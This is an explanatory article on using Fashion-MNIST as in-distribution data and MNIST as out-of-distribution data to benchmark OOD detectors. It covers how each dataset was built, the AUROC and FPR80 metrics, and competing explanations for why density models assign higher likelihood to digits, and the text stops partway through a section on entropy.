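# Training on Fashion-MNIST and testing on MNIST as a benchmark for out-of-distribution detection

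## What are the two datasets, and how is the test run?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different source than a model's training data. An ordinary classifier cannot do this by itself, because it divides its confidence among the classes in its training set and may put nearly all of it on one class even when the input is unfamiliar. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that identifies bacteria from fragments of DNA. Biologists have yet to catalogue most bacteria, so a classifier trained only on the catalogued ones will regularly receive fragments from others and label them as known species. An OOD detector gives every input a detector score, and a threshold on that score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

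To test a detector, researchers need inputs that they already know are in-distribution or OOD. They usually get these by training on one public dataset and using another as the source of OOD inputs. One common pair uses Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, as the in-distribution set and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in the same format, as the OOD set. Ren and colleagues count an input as OOD when its true class is not among the training classes. By that definition, every MNIST image is clearly OOD, because none of the Fashion-MNIST classes is a digit.

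### Density models and classifiers

Detectors for this test come in two families. A density model is a generative model that assigns a likelihood to every possible image. It needs no labels. PixelCNN++, the density model in Ren and colleagues' experiments, works through an image one pixel at a time in a fixed order, and at each pixel gives a probability to every possible grey value, conditional on the pixels before it. The likelihood of the image is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the values actually present. In logarithms, for an image of 784 pixels, this is a sum:

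log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x₇₈₄ | x₁, …, x₇₈₃)

Normalizing flows compute the likelihood using an invertible function that maps the image to a simple distribution, and variational autoencoders give only a lower bound on it. In every case, the simplest detector uses the likelihood as the score, on the assumption that unfamiliar images will get low values.

Papers usually report these likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, or −log₂ p(x) / 784. A lower value means the model gives the image a higher likelihood. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 256 grey values would score 8 bits per dimension on every image. Ren and colleagues' model, trained only on clothes, averaged 2.92 on the clothing test images and 1.64 on the digits, or roughly 2,290 and 1,290 bits per image. It therefore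 gave the digits a higher likelihood, on average, than the clothes.

Classifier-based detectors use a network trained to sort the in-distribution images into their classes, and compute a score from its outputs or internal features. Training them requires labelled images of clothes but no images of digits. The simplest score is the highest class probability. An image that gets 0.98 for "trouser" is treated as more familiar than one that gets 0.35 for "bag" and 0.30 for "sandal". Another score is the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the network spreads them widely. A third method fits a Gaussian distribution to the last-layer activations of each training class, then measures how far a new image's activations lie from the nearest Gaussian. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely each class spreads in different directions.

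### How Fashion-MNIST was made

Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), researchers at the online fashion retailer Zalando, created Fashion-MNIST for classification, not OOD detection. MNIST had become the most widely used testbed in deep learning, even though the best networks already classified more than 99.7% of its digits correctly. They wanted a harder dataset that people could easily use in its place, so they copied MNIST's image size, file format and training/test split. To switch datasets, a user has to change only the address from which the program downloads the data.

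Their raw material was the retailer's own product photography: front-view thumbnails, 51 by 73 pixels, of 70,000 different products for men, women and children. They left out white products, which hardly stand out against the light grey studio background. Each thumbnail then went through seven steps:

1. Convert the picture to the PNG format.
2. Trim any edge whose colour is close to that of the corner pixels, where "close" means within 5% of the maximum possible intensity.
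3. Shrink the picture until its longest edge measures 28 pixels, by skipping some rows and columns.
4. Sharpen it with a Gaussian operator (radius and standard deviation 1.0) whose effect increases near outlines.
5. Extend the shortest edge to 28 pixels and place the picture in the centre of the canvas.
6. Negate the intensities, which makes the light background dark.
7. Convert the result to 8-bit greyscale.

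Because of steps 2 and 3, a product normally spans the frame in at least one direction. Trousers, for example, reach from top to bottom, and a sneaker reaches from side to side. Step 6 reverses the tones of the fabric as well as the background, so a black dress appears bright. The grey levels inside a garment depend on its colour, pattern and shading, and include many intermediate values.

The ten classes are T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandals, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boots. Fashion experts at Zalando assigned the underlying product codes by hand, and a separate team reviewed them. Each class has 7,000 images. Xiao and colleagues drew 6,000 of these at random for training and left 1,000 for testing. Several classes look alike at this resolution, which makes the clothes harder to classify than the digits. A support vector machine with the same settings reached 89.7%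 accuracy on the clothes and 97.3% on the digits.

### How MNIST was made

MNIST is much older than Fashion-MNIST, and some details of how it was made have been lost. *THE MNIST DATABASE* describes how LeCun, Cortes and Burges built it from two collections of handwriting held by NIST, the US standards institute. Census Bureau employees wrote one and high-school students wrote the other. NIST had intended the employees' digits, which were much cleaner, for training and the students' for testing. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two collections so that the training and test digits would be similar, and made sure that no writer appeared in both sets.

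The original MNIST digits were pure black and white. LeCun and colleagues scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels while preserving its proportions, and the anti-aliasing in that step produced grey levels. They then placed the digit in a 28 by 28 pixel image, with its centre of mass at the centre. In the MNIST files, 0 is background and 255 is ink. The Fashion-MNIST images were negated so that they also have low values for the background and high values for the object.

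That account leaves out several details, such as how the original scans were cropped and how coordinates were rounded. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, tried to recover them. They ran a candidate procedure on the 128 by 128 pixel NIST scans, matched each output to the nearest real MNIST digit, studied the worst matches and adjusted the procedure, repeating this several times. With their final version, the largest difference at any pixel is one grey level out of 255 for the median training image, after allowing for the 147 images in 60,000 that are one pixel out of place. This is good evidence that the published outline (the 20-pixel box, the 28-pixel field and the centring by centre of mass) is right.

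It also reports flaws that the outline does not mention. A rounding error in the last step leaves the average digit's centre of mass half a pixel away from the centre of the image. A defect in the resampling code puts faint periodic patterns into the dark parts of thick strokes. Neither flaw has anything to do with what a digit is, but a detector could respond to both because they are regularities in the files it processes.

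Yadav and Bottou also contradict LeCun and colleagues on the order of the test images. On the database's page, LeCun and colleagues describe the first 5,000 as the clean ones, from NIST's original training set. Yadav and Bottou traced the digits to individual writers and found the reverse, with students writing the first 5,001 and 48 Census employees writing the remaining 4,999. Image-by-image tracing is the better evidence. An experimenter who scores only the first few thousand digits to save time therefore gets images from the messier half, not a fair sample.

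### What the files share and where they differ

Two of the figures in the table below are standard constants, which *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* lists for both datasets, for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

The average pixel in Fashion-MNIST is more than twice as bright as the average pixel in MNIST. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026) reports a mean pixel value of 0.2860 and a standard deviation of 0.3530 for Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.1307 and 0.3081 for MNIST. *A Constrained Kuramoto Gradient-Flow System Can Perform High-Accuracy Finite-Time Inference* (2026) reports the same values to three decimals, computed from 50,000 training images of each dataset.

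On average, about 81% of a digit's pixels are exactly zero, based on the 150 non-zero pixels out of 784 reported in *Sparse arrays of signatures for online character recognition* (2013). *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) gives 0.813 for digits reduced to pure black and white. Its formula defines that number as the share of non-zero pixels, but its text treats it as the share of background pixels, and the count of 150 shows that the text is right.

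The mean and standard deviation of the clothing pixels limit how many of them can be zero. If a share q of the pixels is non-zero, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the squared mean is at most q times the mean of the squares. The squared mean is 0.286² = 0.082, and the mean of the squares is 0.286² + 0.353² = 0.206. So q is at least 0.40, and at most about 60% of the clothing pixels can be zero. The same calculation gives a maximum of 85% for the digits, which is consistent with the measured 81%.

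| | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 28 × 28 | 28 × 28 |
| Pixel format | 8-bit greyscale | 8-bit greyscale |
| Training / test images | 60,000 / 10,000 | 60,000 / 10,000 |
| Classes | ten, clothes and accessories | ten, the digits 0 to 9 |
| Source images | 51 × 73 product thumbnails | 128 × 128 black-and-white scans |
| Placement | longest edge fills the frame | digit fits a 20 × 20 box, centred by mass |
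| Mean pixel value (0 to 1) | 0.2860 | 0.1307 |
| Standard deviation | 0.3530 | 0.3081 |
| Pixels equal to zero | at most about 60% (calculated) | about 81% |

A detector can exploit any row in which the columns differ, whether or not the difference concerns clothes and digits as such.

### Running the test

The experimenter first trains the model only on the Fashion-MNIST training images. Ren and colleagues trained their PixelCNN++ for 50,000 steps of 32 images each. For the classifier-based detectors, they trained a small convolutional network for 12 passes over the data, and it then classified 92.3% of the clothing test images correctly.

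Many detectors also have settings to tune. Doing this on MNIST would expose the detector to the test data, so Ren and colleagues used NotMNIST, a set of images of letters, as the OOD validation set. The experimenter must also decide how to rescale the pixel values before they enter the network, which can change the result.

Once the model and its settings are fixed, the detector scores the test images of both datasets. The clothing images come from the test set because a model may fit its own training images unusually closely. The digit labels aren't used, since the only ground truth is which dataset an image came from. Ren and colleagues took equal numbers of images from the two sets. They repeated most of the experiments ten times, with new random starting weights and a new order of training images each time, and reported the average.

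The usual summary of the scores is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution image gets a more "familiar" score than a random OOD image, with ties counted as half. Suppose three clothing images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three digits score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, where higher means more familiar. There are nine pairs of one garment and one digit:

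- The garment at 0.9 beats all three digits.
- The garment at 0.7 beats the digits at 0.3 and 0.2 but loses to the one at 0.8.
- The garment at 0.4 also beats two and loses to the one at 0.8.

Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. On the full test sets, the same calculation uses 10,000 × 10,000 pairs, or 100 million.

The name comes from an equivalent calculation, the area under a curve. The curve plots the share of clothes accepted as familiar against the share of digits accepted, as the threshold falls from the top of the scale. In the example, it rises to 1/3 when the garment at 0.9 is accepted, moves right by 1/3 when the digit at 0.8 is accepted, rises to 1 with the other two garments, and then runs right to the end. The area under it is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1, again 7/9.

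An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. A value well below 0.5 means the score separates the datasets in the wrong direction, rating the digits as more familiar than the clothing. Reversing the sign of the score in the example would turn 0.78 into 0.22. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a density model's likelihood and log-likelihood give the same result.

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but anyone who uses a detector has to pick one. FPR80 measures performance at a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 80% of the clothing images. It is the share of digits that the detector also accepts, so lower is better. With 10,000 clothing test images, the experimenter finds the score that 8,000 of them reach and calculates the share of digits that reach it too. With only three garments and three digits, no threshold accepts exactly 80% of the garments,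 but a threshold of 0.4 accepts all three garments and one digit, which gives a rate of 0.33.

The two measures can rank detectors differently. If one detector scores 10% of the digits above every garment and the rest below every garment, its AUROC is 0.90 and its FPR80 is 0.10. If a second detector scores 15% of the garments below every digit and the rest above every digit, its AUROC is lower, at 0.85, but its FPR80 is zero, because those garments are among the 20% that fall below the threshold.

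## Why did this pair become a common test?

Before Fashion-MNIST existed, researchers often used NotMNIST as the out-of-distribution data for MNIST. NotMNIST is the set of letter images that Ren and colleagues later used for tuning. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained small networks on the MNIST digits and tested them on both the MNIST test images and the letters, which have the same image size. None of the ten digit classes is correct for a letter, so a good method should spread its probabilities widely across them.

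They compared a deep ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that start from different random weights. Monte Carlo dropout averages repeated predictions from one network, with some of its units switched off at random each time. The ensemble's uncertainty about the letters rose quickly as they added networks, while dropout still labelled some letters as digits with high confidence.

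Letters have a drawback as unfamiliar inputs because some look like digits. In this experiment, the networks in the ensemble agreed most on the letter I, which looks so much like the digit 1 that "1" is hard to call a bad answer.

Clothes and digits don't overlap in this way, and researchers soon began to pair them. In July 2018, three months before the result that made the pair well known, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon trained classifiers on Fashion-MNIST and used MNIST as one of several OOD sets in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*. An ordinary classifier's highest class probability gave an AUROC of 0.73, and their best detection score gave 0.93.

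### The 2018 result

That result came from a test of an old proposal to put a density model in front of a classifier and refuse to classify any image with a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, ran the test with a version of Glow, a normalizing flow, small enough to fit on one graphics processor. They trained it on Fashion-MNIST for 100,000 steps and expected it to give the digits a lower likelihood than the clothes, because it had not been trained on digits, but it gave the digits a higher likelihood.

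| Images | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST (bits per dimension) | Glow trained on MNIST (bits per dimension) |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, training | 2.902 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST, test | 2.958 | – |
| MNIST, test | 1.833 | 1.262 |
| Random pixels | 8.686 | – |
| All-black image | 0.339 | – |

The gap between the clothing test images and the digits is 1.125 bits per dimension, or 882 bits (about 611 nats) per 784-pixel image. The model therefore assigns a typical digit a likelihood about 10²⁶⁵ times that of a typical garment.

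Overfitting can't explain this, because the model does only 0.056 bits per dimension, or 44 bits per image, worse on clothes it hasn't seen than on its training images. A few unusual digits don't distort the average either, since a histogram of the log-likelihoods shows the digits as a group shifted towards higher values. The model also doesn't give a high likelihood to everything unfamiliar, as the figure for random pixels shows.

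Nalisnick and colleagues then repeated the test with a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, and the digits again had higher likelihoods. The three models compute or bound the likelihood in quite different ways, so a quirk of Glow probably doesn't explain the result.

They found the same reversal in colour images. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Most of their analysis concerned the colour pair, and later papers often adopted both pairs.

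### Only one direction fails

When Nalisnick and colleagues swapped the datasets, the problem disappeared. A Glow model trained on MNIST gave Fashion-MNIST images lower likelihoods than MNIST images, as the researchers had expected.

The averages in the table imply that a model trained on digits will almost certainly rank the two datasets correctly for a detector, with clothes needing more bits per dimension than digits. A model trained on clothes averages 2.958 bits per dimension on clothes, and a model trained only on digits should do no better on them. The digit model averages 1.262 on digits, so it should need at least 1.7 more bits per dimension for clothes.

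The same figures explain the failure when a model is trained on clothes and tested on digits. The clothing model needs 0.571 more bits per dimension for digits than a model trained on them, or about 448 more bits per image. But when each dataset has its own model, digits need 1.696 fewer bits per dimension than clothes. Under the clothing model, digits therefore still need 1.125 fewer bits per dimension than clothes, the gap that surprised Nalisnick and colleagues. Because digits need fewer bits than clothes under either model, a detector that flags the images needing the most bits works when the clothes are unfamiliar but fails when the digits are unfamiliar.

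Later measurements are consistent with this. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) trained a variational autoencoder with several layers of latent variables on MNIST and used Fashion-MNIST as the OOD set. The plain likelihood bound gave an AUROC of 1.000 and an FPR80 of 0.000.

Researchers also test classifiers in the reverse direction, with MNIST as the training set. *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (2024) describes a network trained on the digits and tested on an equal mixture of digits and clothes. The argument about bits doesn't apply to classifiers, because they don't compute a likelihood for the image. For density models, however, a result in one direction is weak evidence about the other, so comparing papers requires knowing which dataset each model was trained on.

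### How reliably does the failure recur?

Several groups have since measured the AUROC of the plain likelihood, or of a bound on it, for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. Choi, Yoon and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder on many OOD datasets in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021). *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) reports results for a PixelCNN, and *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports them for a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps.

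*Persistently Trained, Diffusion-assisted Energy-based Models* (2023) covers Glow and several energy-based models. An energy-based model computes each image's log-likelihood up to an unknown constant. The constant is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the AUROC.

In the table below, KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets.

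| Model trained on Fashion-MNIST | Source | MNIST | KMNIST | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN | *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* | 0.074 | – | 0.361 |
| PixelCNN++ | Ren and colleagues | 0.089 | – | – |
| Energy-based (DRL) | *Persistently Trained, Diffusion-assisted Energy-based Models* | 0.09 | 0.52 | – |
| Variational autoencoder | Choi and colleagues | 0.161 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
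| Glow | *Persistently Trained, Diffusion-assisted Energy-based Models* | 0.35 | 0.09 | – |
| Diffusion model | *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* | 0.784 | – | – |
| Energy-based (persistent training) | *Persistently Trained, Diffusion-assisted Energy-based Models* | 0.83 | 0.93 | – |
| Energy-based (diffusion-assisted) | *Persistently Trained, Diffusion-assisted Energy-based Models* | 0.93 | 0.98 | – |

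All three kinds of model that Nalisnick and colleagues tested still rank MNIST as more in-distribution than Fashion-MNIST, though the size of the error varies considerably. Results on the other OOD sets are less consistent. The variational autoencoder separates Omniglot perfectly but the PixelCNN does not, and Glow does worse on KMNIST than on MNIST.

The variational autoencoder of Choi and colleagues also reached 0.980 on NotMNIST, 0.999 on SVHN and 1.000 on CIFAR-10. Someone who had tested it only on those sets would have concluded that plain likelihood works well, which is a good reason to include MNIST when testing density models. The last three rows show that the reversal isn't universal, so no one can say that a new kind of density model fails without testing it.

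### How the pair spread

Ren and colleagues adopted both the greyscale and the colour pair in 2019, "following existing literature", and cited Nalisnick and colleagues. They were more interested in bacterial DNA, from which they had built a benchmark because they thought the field needed more realistic tests. They used images partly because the results are easier to visualise, and said they weren't trying to set a record on the image tests.

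Balaji Lakshminarayanan co-wrote the 2016 paper on ensembles, the 2018 paper on density models and the 2019 paper by Ren and colleagues. Over those three papers, NotMNIST went from the test OOD set to the validation OOD set.

Ren and colleagues also put results from two lines of research in one table. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, they listed ten results from classifier-based detectors and four from density models. Anyone with a new detector of either kind could then compare it with these figures.

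van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, did just that. Their detector, DUQ, is a classifier that measures how far an image's internal features lie from the nearest of ten class centres. They wrote that they chose Fashion-MNIST against MNIST because it is a "notably difficult dataset pair", citing Nalisnick and colleagues, and that MNIST against NotMNIST is "much simpler". A year later, *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* listed the pair among four "considered challenging".

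### Is the pair difficult for classifiers?

Nalisnick and colleagues showed that the pair is difficult for density models, which can give digits too high a likelihood. Van Amersfoort and colleagues cited that finding as a reason to test classifiers on the pair, but the finding doesn't support that choice, because a classifier can't fail in that way.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' own results suggest that digits pose no special problem for a classifier. They trained DUQ on Fashion-MNIST and tested it on both NotMNIST, which contains letters, and MNIST. Without the extra training penalty that they recommend, DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.933 on the letters and 0.948 on the digits. The variational autoencoder of Choi and colleagues scored 0.980 on the letters and 0.161 on the digits. Van Amersfoort and colleagues remarked that performance on the Fashion-MNIST and MNIST pair was "already very strong".

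*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) provides similar evidence. It tests classifiers trained on Fashion-MNIST against four OOD sets, including MNIST, and reports that upside-down clothes were the hardest.

The choice still has some merit, because the pair is moderately hard for the simplest classifier scores, although the 2018 result isn't evidence of that. Alemi and colleagues measured only 0.73 for an ordinary classifier, and Ren and colleagues got almost the same figure with a different network. This is probably because a network trained on clothes often splits its probability between similar classes, such as shirt and T-shirt. Many familiar images then get a low top probability, so a low value is a poor sign that an image is unfamiliar. A network trained on digits does this less, which would also make MNIST against NotMNIST easier.

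Others have described the same images as easy to tell apart. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, called both the greyscale and the colour pair "trivially separable", and Ren and colleagues called clothes and digits "quite distinct". These descriptions are consistent with the reports of difficulty. As van Amersfoort and colleagues pointed out, a network trained on both datasets can easily tell them apart. But a detector trains on only one, and how hard its task is depends on the score it uses.

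### Practical strengths

The pair is convenient because the two datasets share an image format, so the experimenter doesn't have to resize the OOD images. CIFAR-10 photographs have to be shrunk and converted to greyscale before a model trained on Fashion-MNIST can process them, and a detector may respond to traces of the conversion.

The test also takes little compute. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a network with three convolutional layers, and *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* describes experiments with 60 models trained on Fashion-MNIST. This makes it practical to repeat runs, which is necessary because some methods' results vary widely between them. Ren and colleagues ran most methods ten times, and the standard error of the AUROC was 0.001 for their best score but 0.105 for a binary classifier trained to recognise artificially corrupted images of clothes. A single run of that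 classifier would therefore be very weak evidence of how well it performs.

Another advantage is that Fashion-MNIST and MNIST share no classes, unlike some other pairs. For example, *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* excludes a comparison involving ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because of duplicate classes.

Finally, there is a long record of published scores. Comparison tables from 2021 and 2023 include methods going back to 2018, all with an AUROC for this pair. The record is less uniform than it looks, though:

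- Ren and colleagues measured 0.221 for WAIC, a score that combines several density models and penalises disagreement among them. Both of the later tables list it at 0.766.
- *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) repeats the 0.994 that Ren and colleagues reported for their own method, but adds that an attempt to reproduce it with their published code failed.
- Choi and colleagues applied the same method to a variational autoencoder and to Glow instead of a PixelCNN++, and got 0.844 and 0.850.
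- Van Amersfoort and colleagues got 0.861 from an ensemble of five classifiers where Ren and colleagues had got 0.839, and attributed the difference to the network architecture.

A gap of a few hundredths between methods from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one of them is better.

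## Why do density models give digits a higher likelihood than the clothes they were trained on?

Researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which contradict each other. A full explanation has to account for why a model trained on clothes gives digits a higher likelihood, why a model trained on digits doesn't do the same for clothes, and why the first model still generates pictures of clothes and never digits.

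### Do digits simply vary less?

Nalisnick and colleagues published an explanation along with their result. They worked it out for the colour pair, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, by approximating the log-likelihood around a reference image x₀:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

The vector g holds the slope of the log-likelihood at x₀ in the direction of each pixel, and the matrix H holds its curvature. Averaging over the OOD images, averaging over the training images and subtracting makes the constant term cancel:

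L_OOD − L_train ≈ gᵀ(m_OOD − m_train) + ½ Tr[H(S_OOD − S_train)]

L is a dataset's average log-likelihood, m is its average image, and S is the matrix of its average squared deviations (and products of deviations) from x₀. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Nalisnick and colleagues assumed that both average images equal x₀, so the first term is zero and each S is an ordinary covariance matrix. If the log-likelihood curves downwards around x₀, as it does near a peak, the dataset with less variance has the higher average log-likelihood.

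To find the sign of the curvature, they looked inside the flow. A flow's log-likelihood has two parts: the log-density of the point to which the flow maps the image, and a volume term that records how much the flow stretches space around the image. In their CIFAR-10 model, the volume term gave SVHN its advantage. They then trained a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, and SVHN still came out ahead. In this constant-volume version the volume term has no curvature, so H comes only from the Gaussian distribution to which the flow maps its images. For greyscale images, their formula reduces to

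L_OOD − L_train ≈ −(a² / 2s²) × Σᵢ (vᵢ,OOD − vᵢ,train)

where vᵢ is the variance of pixel i, s² is the variance of the Gaussian, and a depends on the flow's weights. Since a² and s² can't be negative, only the variances decide the sign.

CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average images, but SVHN has lower variance in all three colour channels (49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10). The formula therefore gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever weights the flow learns. Other results on these two datasets fit this explanation. The likelihood gap stayed roughly constant during training, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models didn't remove it. Moving either dataset's pixels towards mid-grey, which lowers their variance, raised that dataset's likelihood.

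The derivation treats the pixels as uncorrelated and leaves out the derivatives of the small networks inside the flow, even though their outputs change with the image. The claim that the result holds for all weights is therefore too strong.

The assumption of equal means is a bigger problem for clothes and digits. The average pixel value is 0.286 for the clothes and 0.131 for the digits, so the first term may not be zero, and its effect depends on the choice of x₀.

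One natural choice is the average clothing image. For the simplest density model, a Gaussian fitted to the clothes, the density peaks there, so g is zero and the first term vanishes anyway. But S now measures how far the digits deviate from the average clothing image, so it counts the difference in means as extra variance.

A rough estimate of this effect gives every pixel position its dataset's overall mean and variance. The variance is 0.095 for digits and 0.125 for clothes. Adding the squared difference in means, 0.155² = 0.024, raises the digits' figure to 0.119 and removes about four-fifths of the gap. Under a Gaussian with the same variance for every pixel, the digits' lead in log-likelihood falls from 93 nats per image to 18, compared with a lead of about 611 under Glow. In the real datasets, the mean pixel value also varies by position, which could eliminate the remaining lead.

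x₀ could also be an all-black image, since both datasets have a black background. If brightening a pixel there lowers the likelihood, the slopes in g are negative, and the darker digits tend to gain from the first term too. So the first term, which Nalisnick and colleagues dropped, can favour the digits or disappear, and the difference in means can count against the digits elsewhere in the formula. The approximation holds only near x₀, and most garments are far from either reference image. Lower variance may well contribute to the reversal on this pair, but the formula predicts it less clearly than for the colour pair.

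### Likely images and typical images

A second explanation starts from a property of high-dimensional distributions: their most likely points can be very unlike anything they usually produce.

A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel, has its highest density at the origin, where the log-density is −720 nats. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 784 independent squared deviations, so it averages 784, with a standard deviation of about 40. Nearly all samples therefore lie between 26 and 30 units from the origin. Their log-density averages −1,112 nats, so the density at the origin is about 10¹⁷⁰ times that of a typical sample. But the probability of drawing a sample within even 14 units of the origin is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁸, because the region near the origin has so little volume.

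Now suppose the OOD data come from a second Gaussian with the same mean but half the standard deviation. Its samples lie about 14 units from the origin and have an average log-density of −818 nats under the first Gaussian, 294 nats higher than the first Gaussian's own samples. A detector that accepts high likelihoods would accept all of them, even though the first Gaussian would practically never produce one. The first Gaussian is a perfect model of its own data, so poor training can't explain this result.

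A distribution's *typical set* contains the samples it usually produces and nearly all of its probability, but not necessarily its points of highest density. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) attributes the digits' higher likelihood to a possible mismatch between a model's typical set and its region of highest density. On this view, digits lie in a region where the density is high but the total probability is tiny.

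Constant images are an extreme case. Nalisnick and colleagues' clothing model gave an all-black image 0.339 bits per dimension, the highest likelihood of any input they tried, and their CIFAR-10 model did the same for uniform mid-grey, at 0.589. For a model that works pixel by pixel, 0.339 bits corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.79 for each correct pixel value, compared with 0.28 for the digits and 0.13 for the clothes. In clothing pictures, a run of black pixels is likely to continue, so every pixel in an all-black image is easy to predict. But it is a single image with a total probability of about 2⁻²⁶⁶ under the model, so the model won't generate it in practice.

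In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that typical sets are the wrong explanation. Their first objection is that the boundary of a typical set is arbitrary. For a long series of coin tosses with a 75% chance of heads, the typical set contains the sequences with about 75% heads. It excludes the all-heads sequence, even though that is the most likely one. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. So neither size nor total probability justifies rejecting the all-heads sequence and accepting the one it replaced.

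Their second objection concerns the true distribution of clothing images, not the model's. If digits had a high density under the true distribution, a large enough collection of Zalando's photographs would include handwritten digits. The two datasets would also overlap, so no detector could separate them perfectly. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible. Digits appearing among clothing photographs is harder to accept than imperfect detection, because the unavoidable detection error could be far too small to measure on 20,000 test images.

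They also show that when the datasets do overlap, a worse density model can be a better detector, so improving the model doesn't reliably improve detection. They treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 images generated by the first. The second model fitted these images less well than the first (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but separated them from photographs of celebrities slightly better (an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96).

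### Local patterns that digits share with clothes

A density model can do well on clothes without learning what a shirt is. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows mostly learn correlations between nearby pixels and general ways of transforming images, which aren't specific to the training set. Choi and colleagues report a related observation: their variational autoencoder, trained only on clothes, reconstructs digits well. (Their Glow does too, but a flow is invertible, so that says little.)

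*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanism that Schirrmeister and co-authors proposed in 2020. The early layers of a flow respond to fine details such as sharp edges, which all natural image datasets contain. For real images of any kind, these layers produce values tightly clustered around zero, where the flow's Gaussian has its highest density, and this raises the total likelihood regardless of what the image shows.

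*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* tests the idea directly on Fashion-MNIST with a "local" PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel only from nearby pixels above it and to its left. With a horizon of 3, for example, it uses three rows of seven pixels above and three on the left, or 24 in all. The paper trains versions with different horizons on clothes and compares them with a full PixelCNN, which can use all the earlier pixels. The last column of the table converts the gap between clothes and digits to bits per image.

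| Earlier pixels available | Fashion-MNIST (bits per dimension) | MNIST (bits per dimension) | KMNIST (bits per dimension) | Digits' lead over clothes (bits per image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.17 | 1.54 | 2.54 | 1,278 |
| 12 | 2.93 | 1.48 | 2.43 | 1,137 |
| 24 | 2.89 | 1.49 | 2.44 | 1,098 |
| 40 | 2.88 | 1.50 | 2.46 | 1,082 |
| 60 | 2.88 | 1.51 | 2.47 | 1,074 |
| All | 2.78 | 1.50 | 2.48 | 1,004 |

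A model that predicts each pixel from only four neighbours already gives digits a higher likelihood than clothes, and by a larger margin than the full model does. Using the whole image above the current pixel, instead of 24 neighbours, raises the log-likelihood of clothes by 0.11 bits per dimension, or 86 bits per image, and makes almost no difference on digits. Only this gain could reflect the overall shape of a garment, and it is less than a tenth of the digits' lead. Images sampled from the local model have plausible textures but don't depict anything.

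This is the best direct evidence about this pair of datasets. It shows that a model can give digits a high likelihood without mistaking their shapes for clothing, because the local model doesn't represent either shape. Shared patterns explain why a model trained on clothes can predict digits at all, but not why it predicts them better than clothes. For that, the pixels in digit images must also be easier to predict from their neighbours, mainly because so much of each image is black background.

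The experiment covers only PixelCNNs, but the reversal also occurs in other models. Kamkari and colleagues trained a diffusion model on clothes, and using its likelihood to detect digits gave an AUROC of 0.240. They do not find any of the explanations based on network architecture conclusive for diffusion models.

### Entropy

The entropy of a dataset's distribution is the lowest average number of bits per image that any model could achieve on it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use it to split a model's average negative log-likelihood into two parts:

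bits(digits) = H(digits) + KL(digits ‖ model)

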